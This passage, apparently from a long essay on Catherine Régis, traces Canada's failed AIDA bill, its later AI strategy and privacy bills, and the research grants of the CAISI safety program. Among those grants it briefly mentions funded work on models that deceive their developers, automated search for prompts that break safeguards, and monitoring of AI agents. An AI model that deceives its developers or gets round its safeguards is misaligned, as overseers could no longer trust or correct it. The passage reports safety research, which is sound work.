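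The Canadian law might also have to follow the European Union's AI Act, whose final text had come out a week before the hearing. Régis had not yet finished reading its 300 pages. She warned that poor alignment could penalize Canadian companies, and asked how a European law based on risk would fit with a Canadian one based on impact. The two laws were closer than she implied. Later in the hearing, she herself praised AIDA for its risk-based approach, under which duties increase with the risk. The ministry had also already brought its definition of AI closer to the OECD's and copied several features of the European act.

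Garon doubted that a relatively small economy could influence the industry at all. Régis answered that clear action at home would give Canada credibility abroad. Events since then give her answer only limited support. Canada never passed the law, yet Bengio went on to co-chair the UN's scientific panel on AI, so Canadian scientists evidently don't need a national AI act to have influence. The government, however, may be in a weaker position when it asks other countries to accept rules it has not adopted itself.

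### The objection to an imperfect bill

Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, did not want to pass an imperfect bill on something so important, because Parliament might not return to it for five to ten years. He also objected to giving officials a "blank cheque" to write the details. He wanted the bill to begin with a few general principles, as the Canada Health Act does. Civil society groups called AIDA "fundamentally broken", and earlier witnesses had told the committee to start again.

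Bengio answered that an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than a long delay. Perkins's time ran out before Régis could reply to him, but she told the committee that the bill was essential even though it would not fix everything. She shared some of the critics' concerns, above all about the ministry's double role, and thought Parliament could deal with them by amending the bill.

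Perkins was right about some defects and wrong about others. Cabinet could have updated the list of high-impact uses without Parliament. It could probably also have added human rights to companies' assessments, since the bill let it regulate how companies carried them out. But only Parliament could have moved the commissioner out of the ministry, so a mistake about where to put the commissioner might have lasted for years. Masse suggested a permanent joint committee of the House and Senate to oversee AI, and Régis agreed. Such a committee could have drawn attention to a mistake like that, but Parliament would have had to pass a new law to correct it.

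### What Canada did instead

Bill C-27 failed to pass before prorogation ended the parliamentary session in early 2025, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*. Canada therefore got neither the imperfect law Bengio was willing to accept nor the better one Perkins wanted.

On 4 June 2026 Mark Carney's government released a five-year national strategy, "AI for All". It contained no plan for a general AI law, as Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) points out, and the law firm Miller Thomson considers a revival of AIDA unlikely. The strategy's main aim is adoption. In the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), ministers set a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and acknowledged that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. Régis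 had wanted binding law partly to build such trust. The government promised new privacy and online safety laws, but for AI systems themselves it relied mostly on softer measures, including a certification program for trustworthy products, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and $50 million for Canada's AI safety institute, which can test models but not regulate them.

Two bills followed within weeks. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would impose a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a crisis protocol for users who talk about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The bill addresses part of Régis's concern about children. It also comes close to her idea of duties before release, because social media companies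 could not offer accounts to anyone under 16 until a new Digital Safety Commission approved their safety plans.

Perkins's complaint about blank cheques also applies to this bill. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the law professor Geist (2026) criticized the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), by 5 December the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year.

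Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace the federal privacy law for businesses. It includes provisions on automated decisions and allows fines of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, rising to $25 million or 5% for certain offences, according to Gowling WLG. The same new commission would enforce the bill. Unlike AIDA's commissioner, the commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties itself, as Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* explains. Régis had asked for such powers over AI, but under the bill they would apply mainly to the use of personal data.

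The dispute over independence has also returned. The campaign group OpenMedia objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment, and would take over enforcement from the independent Privacy Commissioner. Régis described a very similar conflict in 2024. In September 2026 the bill was still waiting for Parliament's fall session (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). Even if it passes, Parliament Audit does not expect it to take effect until about 2030 (*Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026).

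Parliament has not adopted any of Régis's proposals. The two bills would give a regulator some of the powers she wanted, but only for privacy and online safety, and without the independence she wanted. The strategy's chapter on protecting Canadians contains no plan for human rights impact assessments. Until new laws take effect, Canadians depend on older rules that each cover part of the problem, such as Health Canada's device reviews, Quebec's 2021 privacy reform and a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions by federal institutions. The hypothetical triage company could still sell its software without a human rights assessment, and no federal AI regulator would check the software first unless it counted as a medical device.

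## AI safety research and public debate, December 2024 to December 2026

In November 2024 Champagne opened the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), which the government launched to complement Bill C-27. A month later CIFAR named Régis and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-directors of the institute's research program. The institute survived after the bill died in January 2025.

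### An institute without regulatory power

CAISI funds research on the risks of advanced AI and advises the government about them, but it has no regulatory authority (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). It started with $50 million over five years (Government of Canada, 2024, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). An office in the industry ministry oversees the research agenda and works with similar institutes abroad. The National Research Council, a federal research organization, runs projects on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity. CIFAR has $27 million to fund researchers who propose their own questions, and Régis and Papernot direct this part.

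Régis objected in 2024 to putting an AI commissioner inside the same ministry. The conflict of interest is milder for CAISI, because it makes no enforcement decisions that the ministry could soften, and CIFAR runs its program independently. But the ministry still pays for the program and could decide not to renew it.

At the launch, a senior official told The Logic that the government had not decided whether to try to test models before their release. CAISI later signed a research and testing agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. CAISI also took part in international tests of how models behave in different languages, contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The National Research Council had begun 13 projects, on subjects including deepfake detection and autonomous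 agents. CAISI relies on companies' cooperation to test their systems, a limit that AIDA would have removed for suspect systems by letting a commissioner test them.

### Two accounts of safety

In an interview for *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (Brooks, 2024), Régis described anticipating risks as almost instinctive for a legal scholar. She works with people from other fields to identify how an AI system might infringe human rights and to reduce that danger. She also wants monitoring and remedies throughout a system's life, so that people can respond if a legal or social risk materializes anyway. This goes beyond the pre-release duties she had stressed in Parliament.

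Papernot starts from the algorithm, and his group studies how AI systems perform when someone deliberately tries to make them fail, because that shows the worst case. Its work on privacy led to machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model.

If a hospital trains a chatbot on patients' records and one patient wants her record removed, Papernot's methods could help establish whether an attacker can extract the record and whether the developer can remove it. Régis's legal questions are who must run those checks, what the hospital must tell the patient and what the patient can claim if the record leaks. Protecting the patient requires both a working way to delete the data and a reason for the hospital to use it.

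Papernot told Lowey that cryptography could shift the cost of testing and monitoring an AI system from the regulator and the public to the system's developer. CIFAR can fund research on such a method, but Parliament would probably have to require developers to use it.

### How the council chooses

Régis and Papernot chair a research council whose nine other members come from CIFAR, the National Research Council, the University of British Columbia and the three national AI institutes (Brooks, 2025, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*). CIFAR planned for the council to meet monthly from January 2025 to set priorities and decide which projects to fund.

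The council took its first topics from the International AI Safety Report. They included detecting AI-generated content, using such content to train new models, and privacy in health care (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*). The co-directors chose to begin with known and emerging harms and left aside the possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. They also excluded AI's environmental effects, including energy use, to keep a limited budget on safety. The program has since loosened the first of these limits by funding work on models that deceive their developers.

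Canada has few specialists in this field, so the people who award the money sometimes also receive it. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto sat on the council and won one of the first grants. Another council member, Mathias Lécuyer, later joined a network that the program funds. CIFAR did not state in its announcements of these awards whether either member withdrew from the decision. In September 2025, Régis asked for clearer rules on conflicts of interest at the UN's scientific panel. The council could easily apply the same standard by publishing its own rules.

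Régis and Papernot were still co-directors in February 2026, when they commented on a new round of grants in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). A short list of Régis's positions that IVADO printed under a quotation in October omits the role, but this is weak evidence that she had left it.

### What the program has funded

*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten Catalyst Grants, from June 2025. They gave each project $100,000 for a year and supported up to two postdoctoral researchers. Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building CIPHER, a tool for civil society groups that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference online. Yoshua Bengio is trying to infer the hidden reasons behind a language model's output,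 so that a second system can monitor AI agents and stop dangerous actions. Gauthier Gidel of Université de Montréal is automating the search for prompts that break a model's safeguards.

Another grant funds Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto, who is designing safeguards for chemistry laboratories that run themselves, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box and a digital copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions. McIlraith, who also has a grant, wants to extract formal rules from documents such as a training manual, so that people can read the rules an AI agent is supposed to follow.

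In November 2025 CIFAR added two Solution Networks, larger teams that each receive $700,000 over two years to build something usable. One deals with fake evidence in court. The other, led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University, deals with Nigerian Pidgin English, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often mistake Pidgin for toxic or offensive language, so platforms that rely on them may censor ordinary posts. Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that the team plans to produce the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, with residents of Nigeria helping to evaluate the data and models. Three of the team's six members work at Nigerian universities. The program has thus done better on African representation than Régis's GPAI group, which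 had no African members in 2022.

Canada also joined a $29 million research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The fund supports work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Through CIFAR, four Canadian projects each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has begun to misbehave after release, or whether developers need a more fundamental safeguard.

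Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is working on failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a tester runs 100,000 prompts and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. For a chatbot that answers ten million prompts a day, that could mean 300 failures daily. A company can therefore complete every test before release and still put a system with dangerous faults on the market, which is a good technical reason for Régis's interest in monitoring.

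In March 2026, CIFAR awarded more than $1 million to eight projects. In its call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), it had sought projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars. The eight projects are closer to Régis's own interests than most of the first ten. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, will test when a chatbot's displays of empathy lead people to trust its medical advice too much. Jesse Perla and colleagues at the University of British Columbia are working out how to certify AI for particular professional roles, something current rules on technical malfunctions do not cover. Victoria Lemieux, also at British Columbia, is developing a model of AI governance led by Indigenous communities, with partners who include members of the Secwepemc Nation. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges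 in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) also describes a survey experiment on whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change voters' views more than a single conversation does.

Most of this work is too recent to judge. In CIFAR's review of 2025, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), the co-directors wrote that Canada was "on the right track". The review supports this with measures of activity (12 projects, $2.4 million and more than 55 experts). It also mentions a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading models and work at Mila on protecting vulnerable users of companion chatbots, but reports no findings from the 12 projects.

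### Fake evidence in court

The courts project is the closest to law. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who also shares one of the first Catalyst Grants, directs it with Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo and Osgoode Hall Law School. People have always forged evidence, but Bagheri points out that they can now do it cheaply and at scale. Grossman worries that someone may go to prison, or avoid it, because of a fake video. The project also covers court documents written with language models, which may contain invented material.

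Many litigants can't afford an expert to examine a suspicious recording. People without a lawyer are especially vulnerable because they may not recognize a fabrication. The team therefore plans a free, open-source tool for anyone in the court system. According to CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*, existing detectors are not precise enough and do not fit legal procedure. Grossman wants a transparent tool that "knows when it's not sure about its output".

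That last requirement may matter more than the detection rate. If parties submitted 1,000 videos, 20 of them fake, and the tool caught 70% of the fakes but also flagged 5% of the genuine recordings, it would correctly flag 14 videos and wrongly flag 49. More than three-quarters of its warnings would be false, and it would miss six fakes. The developers of the cardiac arrest tool at SickKids worried about the same problem, but in court an opposing party also has a strong incentive to exploit a false alarm.

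A judge who treated a flag as proof would often reject genuine evidence, but a flag could still be a useful reason to investigate further. The judge might ask for the original file, hear from the person who filmed it or compare it with other recordings. Poor litigants would need a fair chance to respond to the flag, or the free tool would create a new expense for them. The team considers even a partial solution a large improvement, which is reasonable as long as judges understand its limits.

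CIFAR promises that the tool will "support — not supplant" human judgment. At the SickKids workshop, a participant called a similar assumption about busy doctors a myth, and courts have heavy caseloads too. The researchers will have to test both how often the warnings are right and what judges do with them. All seven listed team members work at universities, so they depend on their partners in the courts to study the latter. CIFAR's rules for Solution Networks call for at least one member based where people will use the solution.

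The project also bears on Régis's demand for remedies, because fabricated records would make it even harder for an injured patient to prove what happened.

### A small program during a push for adoption

By March 2026, just over a quarter of the way through the institute's first five years, CIFAR had announced about $4.4 million for 24 projects, roughly a sixth of its $27 million budget. Lowey compared that budget with Amazon's, which was expected to include about US$25 billion a quarter in capital spending in 2025, most of it on AI. At that rate, Amazon spends the program's budget in about two hours. Régis called the gap between private development and public safety research "a challenge" without easy solutions, and argued that it would keep growing unless governments invested in independent work.

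Such a program can't examine every new model, but it can train researchers and fund research that companies have little reason to do, such as studies of how chatbots treat Pidgin speakers. Computing power is a tighter limit. Papernot said even the federal government's separate $2 billion for computing was "just keeping us afloat".

The government has since put more money into safety. Its June 2026 strategy pledged another $50 million for CAISI, along with $130 million to commercialize AI research (McLauchlan, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, 2026). The strategy totalled $2.3 billion (Riehl, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, 2026), so CAISI's share was about 2%. In September the government gave $150 million to LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that is building a new kind of AI model (Yoon, *Canada is investing $150M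 to make AI safer. Will it work?*, 2026). LawZero has one main technical approach and received more than five times the budget of Régis and Papernot's program, which spreads its risk much more widely.

Régis said in June 2025 that the worldwide shift from AI safety towards adoption worried her, but she thought Canada could use its research as a form of soft power (iNFOnews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). That February, she had told a webinar, "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," and warned that neglected safety problems would set adoption back later.

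Régis's first claim is too strong. IVADO itself observed in December 2026 that employees at many Canadian companies were taking up AI faster than their boards could understand the risks. People evidently use tools that nobody has shown to be safe. Her second claim is more convincing, because a serious accident can still turn customers or governments against a technology in wide use. But it gives a minister who wants quick results less reason than the first does to pay for safety now.

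### Company boards, intimate images and a mock trial

IVADO made its observation in *Gouvernance de l'IA en entreprise* (2026), which announced a paper on how company boards should oversee AI. Among the TSX 60, an index of large companies on the Toronto stock exchange, 93% named AI as an important risk in 2026, up from 75% a year earlier. The share reporting direct board oversight of AI rose from 58% to 87%, or by about 17 companies. Few of these companies specified what they were doing about the risks, so the figures show that more boards mention AI but give much less evidence of how well they supervise it.

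The paper recommends that directors learn more about AI and that companies update their risk management. It also recommends clear public policy, because boards face fragmented Canadian rules and changing expectations abroad. Régis was one of five panelists in the discussion on which IVADO based the text, and one of four members of the editorial committee that approved it, so the recommendations are collective. They are milder than her 2024 testimony, since companies could follow all the advice to boards without any new law.

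The paper is the second in IVADO's series on the future of AI in Canada. IVADO produces the series with CIFAR and CEIMIA, the Montréal centre that had supported Régis's GPAI group. Elissa Strome, who sits on the CAISI research council, is also on the editorial committee.

Régis was firmer in October 2026, when IVADO and the Eon Institute published a report comparing how Canada and Mexico deal with intimate images made or shared with AI without consent. She did not write the report, but in a statement for IVADO's *Images intimes non consensuelles facilitées par l'IA* (2026) she called for clear rules and institutions able to enforce them, and urged middle powers such as Canada and Mexico to act together. The report's findings support her emphasis on enforcement, since Mexico already has a law against such images but only 0.5% of complaints there reach the courts.

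Régis and Jean-Luc Parouty, a research engineer in Grenoble, organized *Juger l'IA* ("Judging AI"), a mock trial for the general public scheduled for 11 November 2026 at Université de Montréal. Researchers and students were to play the judge, lawyers and witnesses. A real chatbot would take part live, and the audience would give the verdict. The charges included the opacity of algorithms and AI's environmental impact, a subject the CAISI program had left out.

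Régis told Augereau (2026), in *Colloque en lumière*, that she wanted people to leave with the idea that human choices shape AI, so people can question and regulate it, and that it is neither a miracle nor an inevitable threat. She thought public debate was often too technical or too sensational, and that a trial would make the audience hear both sides.

Making AI the defendant in a trial conflicts somewhat with Régis's earlier position. As co-chairs at GPAI, she and Chatila had rejected the idea that software should be held responsible for what it does, and the format could suggest that it should. The show can avoid this if the witnesses keep bringing the discussion back to the people who built, sold and used the system. Régis hoped to take the show to Quebec's colleges and universities afterwards, with a teaching kit for students and the public.
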